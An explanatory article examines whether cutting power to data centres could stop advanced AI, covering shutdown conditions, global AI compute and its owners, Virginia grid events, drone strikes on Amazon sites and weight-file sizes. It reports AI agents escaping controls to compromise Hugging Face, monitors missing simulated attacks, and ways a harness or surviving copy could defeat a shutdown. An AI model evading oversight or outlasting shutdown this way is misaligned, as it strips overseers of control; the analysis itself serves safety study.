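# Would shutting down data centres remove advanced AI? The "pull the plug" argument examined

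## The "pull the plug" argument and the parts of an AI system

The "pull the plug" argument is a common reply to the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerous and escape human control. Its supporters point out that AI is software, that computers stop without electricity, and that people run the power stations. The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". It returned to politics in September 2026, mostly under the label "kill switch".

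Researchers use "loss of control" to mean that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. By that definition, a system that somebody can easily switch off is still under control. The plug argument therefore implies that loss of control cannot happen, or that it can last only until someone reaches a switch.

In its strongest form the argument has three premises:

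1. Every AI system runs on physical machines.
2. Those machines need a continuous supply of electricity.
3. People control that supply.

Therefore people can always stop AI.

The "pull the plug" argument is better than its critics sometimes allow. It holds whether or not the AI is honest or well designed, and nobody needs to understand how the system works to cut its power. It also holds however capable the AI is, because a chip without power cannot compute anything.

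The argument is weak at the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Each machine has someone who can cut its power, but it does not follow that any one person can cut the power to all of them, or even that a group could agree to do it. Thierry Poibeau, an AI expert at the French National Centre for Scientific Research, made this point in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an agency report from September 2026, saying that a great many companies run AI and no single person controls all of it. The meaning of "AI" also changes between the premises and the conclusion. In the premises it means a program running on a machine, but in the conclusion it could mean that program, every copy of the same model, or the technology as a whole.

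### From Turing's remark to the kill-switch debate

The British mathematician Alan Turing mentioned switching off thinking machines in a radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), which the archive at King's College, Cambridge, dates to 15 May. He was explaining why people dislike the idea of such machines, one reason being that a machine might think better than its makers. Even if people could keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", Turing said, the species would "feel greatly humbled".

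In the most famous early statement of the idea, Turing mentions the switch only as a concession, in a sentence about human pride, and does not argue that it would work. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* treats the remark as a joke with some common sense in it, which seems about right. The remark also suited the hardware of the time, since a computer in 1951 was a single installation in one room with its operators beside it. Turing thought that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the one in Manchester, but a machine of that size would presumably have had a switch too.

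Barack Obama gave his version in an interview with Wired, published online on 12 October 2016, according to MIT News. Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, had said that general AI would need a dozen or two more breakthroughs and that people could watch for them. Obama answered with a laugh that somebody had to stay "close to the power cord" and pull it "right when you see it about to happen", according to an extract published by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. Whether or not he was joking, his reply requires somebody to recognise that general AI is about to arrive.

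President Donald Trump dropped the condition. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes him as saying that "we always have something to stop them" and then mentioning "a little gear". *Тръмп издаде голямата "малка" тайна за изкуствения интелект*, in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, traces the remark to an interview with Bev Turner of the British channel GB News, where Trump was answering a question about AI turning against humanity. Roll Call's transcript, *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump* (2026), is dated 2 September. Trump did not explain what the device was.

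The subject drew wide attention within two weeks. Hall recounts in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower progress at the frontier, with support from Elon Musk and from Sam Altman of OpenAI. On 14 September Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that most large laboratories already had ways to "pull the plug". Rai reports in *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder* that Clark wondered whether governments should make such a switch compulsory and let a third party verify it. Members of Congress had already introduced bills to that effect. Also on 14 September, Trump called warnings of an AI takeover a hoax.

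Several specialists whom reporters consulted disliked the metaphor. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that one big switch can stop every machine in a factory, but that for AI such a switch is closer to "an aspiration than a reality". Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the single switch "reductive" because it would have to cover so many interconnected technologies. These objections are fair, but they apply more to the metaphor than to the argument, since a shutdown could still work with many switches if people can reach them all.

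### What has to be in place for a model to run

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most people see one only through a chat window, which hides nearly all the parts a shutdown would have to act on.

The model itself is a very long list of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one step of a calculation affects the next, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets their values, and the developer then stores them as files, which can be copied any number of times. A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights and sells access only as a service, and open-weight if the developer publishes them for anyone to download and run.

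A model's weights do nothing while they are stored on a disk. To run the model, an operator loads them into the memory of specialised chips, usually several per copy because the largest models do not fit on one. The chips and their cooling need electricity. If the power fails, the model stops running at once and the chips lose whatever was in their working memory, but the weights remain on the disk, just as documents on a laptop survive a flat battery.

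The network connects the chips inside the building to one another, and it also carries requests in from outside and answers or actions back out. If an operator cuts only the outside connection, the system can still compute but can no longer reach anything outside the building. Staff replace failed parts, hold the passwords, pay the electricity bill and decide which model runs on which machines. Without them, a data centre would keep running at first, but faults would accumulate.

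*AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, a newspaper article from the September debate, quotes the law professor Thinh Nguyen on the "harness", the software around a model that gives it memory, instructions and tools. A model needs a harness to act on its own, and the two together make an agent. Nguyen compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. This separation complicates pulling the plug, because if one company shuts off its model, the harness can call another company's model and continue. Nguyen estimates that a harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code.

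### Why training takes so much more computing than use

Training is the computation that produces the weights, which start as random numbers. The developer's machines have the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the machines adjust the weights according to how well the attempts score. Inference, also called serving, means running a trained model to produce answers or actions, which does not change the weights.

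Engineers measure computing in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb gives the scale. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from one token takes about six, since the machines must also work backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training text:

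- training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP in total
- inference takes about 2 × N FLOP per token

Suppose, in round figures, that a model has 100 billion weights and learns from 10 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴, which is thirty billion times less. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. At that rate, the answer takes half a second of arithmetic, while training would take the same chip about 475 years. Developers therefore train on many chips at once, and ten thousand would finish in about two and a half weeks. Even an agent that wrote ten million tokens during a long job would use only about a three-millionth of the computing used in training.

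A company with hundreds of millions of users may still spend more on inference for all their requests than on training. But inference consists of small, independent tasks, and a handful of chips can handle each one. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into a few very large clusters with fast links. Closing the largest sites would therefore make it much harder to train new models than to run existing ones.

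### Four aims

How well pulling the plug works depends on the goal. Public discussion tends to blend four goals: stopping a running system, withdrawing one model, removing a level of capability from the world, and halting further progress.

Stopping a running system means ending the processes that are currently producing answers or actions. This is what most people picture, and cutting the power achieves it if the right machines are shut off. Operators seldom need to cut the power, though. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

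To withdraw a model, its owner has to delete or lock away every copy of the weights so that nobody can start it again. Cutting the power does almost nothing to achieve this. If a closed model's files have never left the developer, the company might be able to do it in an afternoon, provided it has a good record of where the copies are. With an open-weight model, the developer does not know who has the files, so it cannot tell them to delete their copies.

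Removing a level of capability from the world takes much more than withdrawing one model. If the worry is that AI can now do something dangerous, withdrawing one model that can do it leaves competing models in place, including those in other countries and on private machines. People would also still know how to train another.

Halting further AI progress is in one respect easier than removing a capability, because existing models can stay where they are. It mainly requires stopping the training of better models, which needs large clusters. These are hard to hide and few in number compared with the places where a finished model could run. However, the halt has to last, since a one-hour shutdown is enough to stop a running system but would barely delay progress.

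In September 2026 Amodei asked for slower progress, while Clark discussed a way to turn off systems that had become dangerous. Newspapers treated the two as a single debate about a kill switch. But a company could have a flawless switch for its own servers without changing the pace of the industry.

### The conditions for a successful shutdown

The fullest recent treatment of the argument is in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study from October of how AI could contribute to human extinction, collapse or permanent disempowerment. The paper is conceptual, with no experiments or probabilities. It calls switching off a model on known infrastructure a practical and effective safeguard. But people who rely on shutdown make what the paper calls the shutdown assumption, which is that somebody identifies the danger in time, that the danger is in components people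 can reach, and that interrupting it creates no greater hazard.

A further requirement, that no working copy remains elsewhere, deserves a place of its own, because a team can find and stop every machine at a site and still fail on this point. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it under distributed systems, where they observe that stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the other parts depend on it or if people can interrupt those too. That makes four conditions:

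- somebody notices the danger in time
- people can find the hardware and reach it
- no working copy remains elsewhere
- stopping does less harm than continuing

AI companies have provided some evidence about how well they can notice misbehaviour by their systems. Anthropic uses AI to monitor AI, and tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. According to Axios, the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 of the 40 in all ten. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the figures probably understate how often the monitors would catch cruder misbehaviour. OpenAI changed its procedures after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. An automated monitor now alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.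 OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which is encouraging, though such a claim is easier to make in hindsight.

Detecting a problem late is sometimes as bad as not detecting it. Once other people or programs have acted on a system's output, a shutdown prevents further damage but doesn't undo the earlier damage. Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. They add that automatic limits can shorten this sequence by acting on a warning sign before anyone knows what is wrong, although such limits also produce false alarms.

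Finding and reaching the hardware takes both technical means and authority. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that defenders have plenty of tools for isolating a system if they know where it is running. Vermeer considers it trivial to cut off a single building ("You literally unplug a cable"). Doing the same across the world would be almost impossible. An engineer who finds the right machine in somebody else's data centre still needs permission from the owner or a court to disconnect it.

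Whether stopping an AI system does less harm than letting it continue depends on how much else runs on the same machines. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, warned in NDTV's report that cutting off computing power will become harder to use as a kill switch as institutions build AI into their work, because legitimate uses would stop too. An organisation can have the legal right and physical access needed to stop a system, yet have no workable way of doing without it. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, regards this growing dependence as a more concrete risk than a machine with a will of its own. The case for stopping also depends on the size of the danger. Even very heavy losses might be worth accepting in a real catastrophe, but a chatbot's rudeness would not justify shutting down a hospital's systems. The people deciding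 may not yet know how serious the danger is.

Backups can make an AI system easier or harder to shut down, depending on what they duplicate. Sienicki and Sienicki list the availability of independent fallbacks among the things that make intervention possible, since a hospital with a second system can keep running without the first. But extra copies of the dangerous system itself make it harder to stop.

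### One case where the plug works and one where it fails

Suppose a company serves a closed model from its own data centre, and an agent built on that model starts deleting customers' files. Customers complain, and the logs show which processes are responsible. The company knows which servers they run on, the weights have never left its storage, and it can switch back to last year's model by the evening. All four conditions therefore hold. Staff revoke the agent's credentials and stop the processes, and if the software does not respond, they cut the power to the racks. This example leaves open whether a more advanced system could be stopped as easily. In a post that NDTV quotes, Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, described an emergency shutdown of this kind of centralised system as "theoretically and practically possible".

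Many real incidents may look like this. Vermeer thought that local measures could be enough for those seen up to September 2026. Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher, went further. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports an interview in which he blamed the Hugging Face affair on a badly engineered sandbox, the sealed environment that should have contained the agents, rather than on runaway AI. If McGraw is right, better containment and an ordinary off switch would deal with such cases. However, that judgement concerns the systems of 2026, and people who raise the alarm mostly worry about later ones.

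As an example of when pulling the plug would fail, Papernot imagined somebody using AI to spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The defenders would have to interrupt every copy simultaneously, "device by device by device". They might notice the worm on its first day and still fail on the other conditions. They would not know where all the machines were, most of the owners would be strangers, any copy they missed could start the spread again, and the infected devices would be doing useful work for somebody. If the company that trained the model switched off its own data centre, it would remove only one host among thousands.

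Nguyen's harness supports a similar conclusion for a different reason, since it can move from one company's model to the next. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee success. That might not be necessary, because a harness can't do anything without a model, and the companies that serve models could in principle all refuse it. A shutdown would also fail if the harness and an open-weight model were on the same private computer, where the agent could keep running without the internet.

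## Where AI computing power is, and what happens when a site is lost

A shutdown by one company would not stop Papernot's worm or Nguyen's harness. The effect of a wider shutdown of data centres depends on how much AI computing power there is and who owns it. No public register records either, and most of the usable figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

### How much AI computing exists

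Epoch AI compiles its totals from chip makers' earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports. Because chips differ in speed, it converts them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. It divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for an Nvidia H100. A recent Google chip equals about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

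In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. With servers, networks and cooling included, a site typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so the total would be roughly 20 gigawatts.

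The estimate soon went up. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months after sale to start running in a data centre, about 16 million of these were in operation at the end of the year. If it takes six months, about 12 million were. Cutting the power would stop only the chips in operation, leaving millions in storage or unfinished data centres for anyone who wanted to start again.

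Epoch AI gives most of its estimates an uncertainty range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. It is surest about Nvidia, which discloses the most, and least sure about Amazon's own chips. It tracks five makers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and leaves out the smaller ones. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but this hardly affects the total because so much of the stock is new. The unit is also rough, because it is based on chips' specifications, and real performance depends on the task.

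Finding the buildings is harder than counting the chips. Epoch AI keeps a separate database of AI data centres, which it finds using news reports, satellite images and permit files. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database covered 46% of the AI computing in operation (range 30% to 79%). It then listed 96 sites, with a combined capacity that Epoch AI puts at 15.1 gigawatts for computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. The largest site draws more than a gigawatt.

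After a long search with good satellite images, the research group Epoch AI can account for perhaps half of the world's AI computing power. Some of the rest is in sites under 100 megawatts, which attract little attention but could add up to a lot. Some is in older data centres, since Epoch AI mostly lists those that opened in 2024 or later. A government could find more because it can demand electricity and customs records, but only within its own borders.

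### Who owns it and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known in the industry as hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies had just over 5% in total, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. A later count by country in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, based on customs records, finds that 72% of the AI computing added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

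Five companies control more than two-thirds of the machines used for AI, and a similar share is in one country. This concentration would make a shutdown easier, but someone would still need the authority to make those companies stop.

But the companies that own chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15%, so the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the total. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because neither company publishes how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its other operations.

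The rest of the computing goes to smaller developers, to companies running open-weight models, and to systems that few people think of when they worry about AI. Third-party estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI computing to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Closing every AI data centre would stop these uses too.

Virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If one of these developers could not or would not stop a system, the provider could still turn off the machines. But a developer that loses one provider can rent from another. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025, and in 2026 it added the cloud company CoreWeave and rented a whole data centre from xAI, a competitor.

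### How fast it grows

Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Its newer estimate, from 29 October 2026, covers the new capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter. These sales have doubled every nine months since 2024, which is growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year. In 2023 they grew roughly sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

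Both figures can be right, because 3.3 is the growth factor for the whole stock and 2.5 is the factor for sales, which add to it. If sales keep growing by a steady factor, the stock eventually grows by the same factor, so 2.5 is the better guide to the near future. At that pace, the stock would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to about 50 million by the end of 2026.

The number of AI agents that the world's chips can run may be growing even faster. In a November 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times. The agent measure includes the effects of memory and the links between chips, which the H100-equivalent leaves out. A shutdown that cut raw computing capacity to an earlier year's level might therefore leave the world able to run more agents than it could in that year.

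### If the five largest owners lost everything

The five hyperscalers held 71% of the January total of 15 million H100-equivalents. If all their AI chips stopped for good, about 4.4 million H100-equivalents would remain. At growth of 3.3 times a year, the world total one year earlier was 15 ÷ 3.3, or about 4.5 million. The largest shutdown that five companies could carry out would therefore return the world to roughly the AI computing power it had a year before.

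Strictly, the 71% belongs with the later estimate of 20 million, since both describe the end of 2025. That leaves 5.8 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.4 million, but the setback in time is the same, because it depends only on the share lost and the rate of growth. If a fraction s of the computing disappears and the total had been growing by a factor g each year, the setback in years is ln(1/(1 − s)) ÷ ln(g). For a loss of 71%:

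| Growth per year | What the rate describes | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | total capacity since 2022 | about 12 months |
| 3 times | total capacity during 2025 | about 14 months |
| 2.5 times | newly sold capacity since 2024 | about 16 months |

The setback is longer if computing power grows more slowly, but not by much. Even at the slowest of these growth rates, losing 90% of the world's AI computing power would set it back only about two and a half years.

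Capacity could recover faster than these figures suggest. If the stock tripled in 2025, makers sold about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grew 2.5 times in 2026, they would reach around 33 million. The five companies would lose about 14 million, which chip factories would replace in six or seven months if they carried on as before.

That assumes the buyers have somewhere to put the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so if the buildings were also lost, construction might determine how long replacement took. Chip makers could not do much to speed up replacement either. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as the factor now limiting the growth of AI computing, and says new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. If the owners had only switched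 their machines off, they could turn most of them back on whenever they chose.

Such a loss would be more than enough to stop a system running only on the five companies' machines. If the system also ran on a smaller cloud, at xAI or in China, it would continue there. A shutdown on this scale would not withdraw a model, because the files would still be on the disks.

It would not remove a level of capability either. The surviving 4.4 million H100-equivalents are about two and a half times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 (1.74 million), and more than eleven times what OpenAI was using a year before that. They would be scattered among many owners, which is a real obstacle to training, but some large clusters would survive. In late 2026 the site with the most computing power, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, belonged to none of the five. The model in the earlier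 round-number example, which took ten thousand chips two and a half weeks to train, would take that site about four hours if training speed rose in proportion to the number of chips. In practice the speedup would be smaller, and today's frontier models take far more computing than that example, but the site would clearly be large enough to train capable models.

This shutdown would work best as a way to slow AI progress. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose most of the machines they rent, and their next models would be delayed, possibly by a year or more. Developers in China and xAI, which has its own data centres, would lose much less and might move ahead. The delay would shrink as new chips arrived, so a lasting halt would have to include chip factories as well as data centres.

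### What happens when the grid supply fails

A data centre can keep running after its electricity supply is cut. The *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes the sequence. A battery system takes over at once, either one large unit for a whole section of the building or many small ones in the racks. The batteries cover a brief disturbance or, in a longer outage, the time it takes to start a generator. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts. The site can then run for as long as it has fuel, and tankers can bring more.

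The largest AI sites are partly an exception. Epoch AI notes that builders often install enough generators to carry a data centre's full load, but that the backup at the biggest AI sites is increasingly much smaller. Training tolerates outages better than a service such as payments does, because developers save the weights at intervals and lose only the work since the last save and the time spent waiting. If somebody cut the grid supply to a whole region, a giant training site might therefore stop within minutes while an ordinary cloud data centre nearby kept serving finished models. This would help somewhat to slow progress, but it would be poorly suited to stopping a system that is already running.

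Cloud companies also prepare for losing a whole building. Amazon groups its data centres into 39 regions around the world (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Each region has at least three "availability zones", far enough apart that one accident should not affect two of them, but within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. If a data centre fails, others in its zone take over its work. Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that this happens every day, mostly unnoticed, but that losing several data centres in one zone could leave too little capacity for the work.

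AI services are probably harder to move to other sites than ordinary websites are. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that AI computing was in short supply and that the hourly price of renting chips had risen by about 30% during the year. A company that lost a large AI site would have few idle chips elsewhere, and might have to pause training or turn away some customers. But if it gave priority to the model that somebody was trying to stop, that model could keep running even after several sites were lost. To stop a system, an operator has to stop it in the software that assigns work to machines. Otherwise, that software may restart it in another building.

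### Accidental tests in Virginia

Virginia has a very large concentration of data centres, and three times between 2024 and 2026, many of them disconnected from the grid at the same time. These facilities did all kinds of computing, not only AI.

At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a transmission line and caused a series of voltage dips, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and NERC established that all of it came from data centres. The data centres' own protective equipment, not the utility, had switched them to backup power. In *Data Center Event*, a set of NERC slides, Bauer (2025) counts about 60 loads of 2 to 85 megawatts each. Around 1,260 megawatts did not return for hours, largely because some data centres have a control that counts disturbances and, after several in quick succession, keeps the site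 on backup until staff reconnect it by hand.

A second event, on 17 February 2025, also involved about 1,500 megawatts, according to PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States. In the third, on 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power after a fault on a transmission line, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). It was the largest event of this kind that PJM, where Wharton works, had seen. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* gives a lower figure of more than 3,000 megawatts.

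PJM describes data centres leaving the grid in two waves. The first removed 2,970 megawatts of demand, which raised the voltage, and the high voltage then caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave. (The two figures add up to slightly more than the total, and the findings are preliminary.) Demand in the area of the local utility, Dominion, fell by 22% in about a minute. PJM rebalanced its grid within nine minutes, and the data centres returned within 30.

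Neither PJM nor NERC reports that any computers stopped. The engineers were bothered that the data centres had switched to their own power over a fault that the grid had cleared normally. "They should not disconnect from the grid," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee. Data centres would also switch to their own power if someone tried to stop AI at the power station, because they prepare for losing the grid. To stop the machines quickly, somebody has to act inside the data centre or through its operator's software.

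The Virginia events also suggest that a sudden shutdown would cause problems for other electricity users. Frequency and voltage rise across the grid when a large load is suddenly lost, and PJM warns that such spikes can damage equipment or set off further disturbances. The grid coped with the loss of 3.8 gigawatts. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have about five times that capacity, although they are spread over several grids and rarely all run at full power. NERC is also concerned about reconnection, because a large load that comes back all at once is hard to balance. A careful shutdown would have to happen in stages agreed with the grid operators, which would take time that an emergency might not allow.

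In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told NERC to submit a first set of standards for large computing sites by the end of the year. Requirements for sites to stay connected through brief disturbances should follow in 2027. The rules are meant to keep the grid stable, but one draft provision could also matter for a shutdown. According to Wharton, it would require the owners and operators of large computing sites that use 50 megawatts or more to register with NERC. The United States would then have an official list of many of the sites that Epoch AI now has to find from satellite images.

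### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The buildings in Virginia were never in danger, but in March 2026 Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, during its war with the United States and Israel. Chan reports that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly and that another came down close to a third, in Bahrain.

The first strike came on 1 March. Amazon initially said only that "objects" had hit the building and caused sparks and fire. The fire department then cut the power to the site, including the generators, according to Amazon's notice in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Pulling the plug worked in this case because people at the site could turn off the backup power too. Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

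Two of the three availability zones in the UAE were badly impaired. The third kept working, but some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two, according to an Amazon statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. One zone in Bahrain also lost power. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, writes that zones usually back each other up, but that this failed when two were lost at once. Amazon's basic computing, storage and database services failed, which took down several of the UAE's largest banks, two payment platforms and the taxi and food delivery app Careem. More than 109 of Amazon's own services were down or degraded in the UAE, according to Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted*.

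Amazon advised its customers to restore systems from backups in other regions and direct traffic away from the Gulf. The software company Red Hat, which runs services on Amazon's machines, passed this advice to its users on 2 March and recommended Europe, according to Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026). In Bahrain, where only one zone was down, some services recovered within a day or so by moving traffic to the other zones, according to Amazon's log in IsDown's *Increased Connectivity Issues and API Error Rates* (2026). Some banks, hospitals and government agencies had working systems available abroad but could not use them, because the law required them to keep their data in the country. Christian says these customers had to wait.

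At the end of April, 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted, and Amazon expected the repair to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Fire and water had added to the damage from the drones, and further strikes had followed up to early April. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* points out that the fragile truce and a worldwide chip shortage also made rebuilding harder. An owner rebuilding in peacetime, with parts available, would presumably be quicker.

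Accounts differ on how far the disruption spread. Chan wrote on 3 March that it was local and limited, unlike earlier software faults at Amazon that had caused outages around the world. Six weeks later, Christian described regional and global disruption, but all the banks and apps Christian names are in the Gulf, so the evidence favours Chan. A faulty update, unlike a drone strike, can reach every region of a cloud company in minutes. Stopping a service everywhere may therefore be easier for the company that runs it than for an air force.

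This does not show that AI computing as a whole would survive an attack. Amazon has 39 regions with at least three zones each, or at least 117 zones, and the strikes impaired three of them. Customers could move to Europe because sites there were untouched and had spare capacity. If most of the world's large sites had failed in the same week, customers would have had nowhere to move, and the banks that recovered in March would have stayed offline. The sites that were hit were also not mainly for AI, so the strikes provide little evidence of how a developer would cope with losing a major training centre.

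The strikes show that wrecking a building can permanently destroy data that has no copy elsewhere. In a later notice, reproduced in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*, Amazon admitted that it could not restore anything held only in one of the UAE zones. By then, most customers were running again in other regions, using backups or data they had managed to copy out.

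## Trained models as files, and which copies would survive

Amazon's customers in the Gulf permanently lost data only where they had a single copy of it. The same applies to trained models, because a model's weights are ordinary files. Whether a model survives the loss of one data centre, or of most of them, depends on how many copies exist and who holds them.

### What stays when the power goes off

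A power cut wipes the chips' working memory but not the stored weights, because memory and storage drives hold data in different ways. Working memory keeps each bit as a tiny electric charge that the hardware must refresh many times a second. A hard disk records bits as magnetised spots and a solid-state drive traps charge behind an insulating layer, and neither needs power to keep its contents. (Solid-state drives do leak slowly and can lose data after months or years on a shelf, so a very long blackout would eventually ruin some copies.)

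Deleting a file often leaves its data on the drive for a while, because the computer first removes only the record of where the file is. To be certain the data is gone, an owner has to overwrite it or destroy the drive. Owners who encrypt their weights can instead destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including any in backups they have forgotten about.

### How big the files are

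The size of a model's file depends on the number of weights, also called parameters, and the number of bits used for each:

file size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with one trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte. An ordinary connection between servers carries 10 billion bits a second and would copy that file in about 13 minutes.

Real models are now larger than this example. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which covers open-weight models with more than 150 billion weights. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number, and its published files total 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* by the programmer Simon Willison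 (2026).

At 8 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes. But Nvidia says Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights, which halves the formula's result to 1.4 terabytes. The files total 1.56 terabytes, and the difference is probably scaling factors that the 4-bit format needs, plus some parts of the model stored more precisely. The files fit on a single two-terabyte drive and would take 21 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit link, or about three and a half hours over a fast home connection of one gigabit. K3.1 Pro should be about the same size if Moonshot kept the format.

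Several other strong open-weight models are much smaller. The table applies the formula to five models from the list at Artificial Analysis, so actual files will differ somewhat:

| Model | Weights | Size at 8 bits | Size at 4 bits | Time to copy the 4-bit version at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 19 minutes |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 0.77 TB | 0.39 TB | 5 minutes |
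| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 0.75 TB | 0.38 TB | 5 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 0.55 TB | 0.28 TB | 4 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 0.18 TB | 0.09 TB | just over a minute |

People outside the company can shrink a published model further by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits but loses some quality. Somebody has already made a quantised version of Kimi K3, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which by the formula should need a little under 0.9 terabytes.

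### Closed weights: few copies, but more than one

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights in a small number of guarded places, though more than one might expect. Training leaves a series of saved versions, and engineers then make compressed versions for serving and adapted ones for particular products. A sensible company also keeps backups in another building, since a fire could destroy weights that were very expensive to produce. Any of these copies could be used to restore the model or something close to it.

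OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so running their models usually means putting copies of the weights on a cloud provider's hardware. To delete a model completely, the developer would need the provider's cooperation, or would need to have encrypted every copy and then destroy the key.

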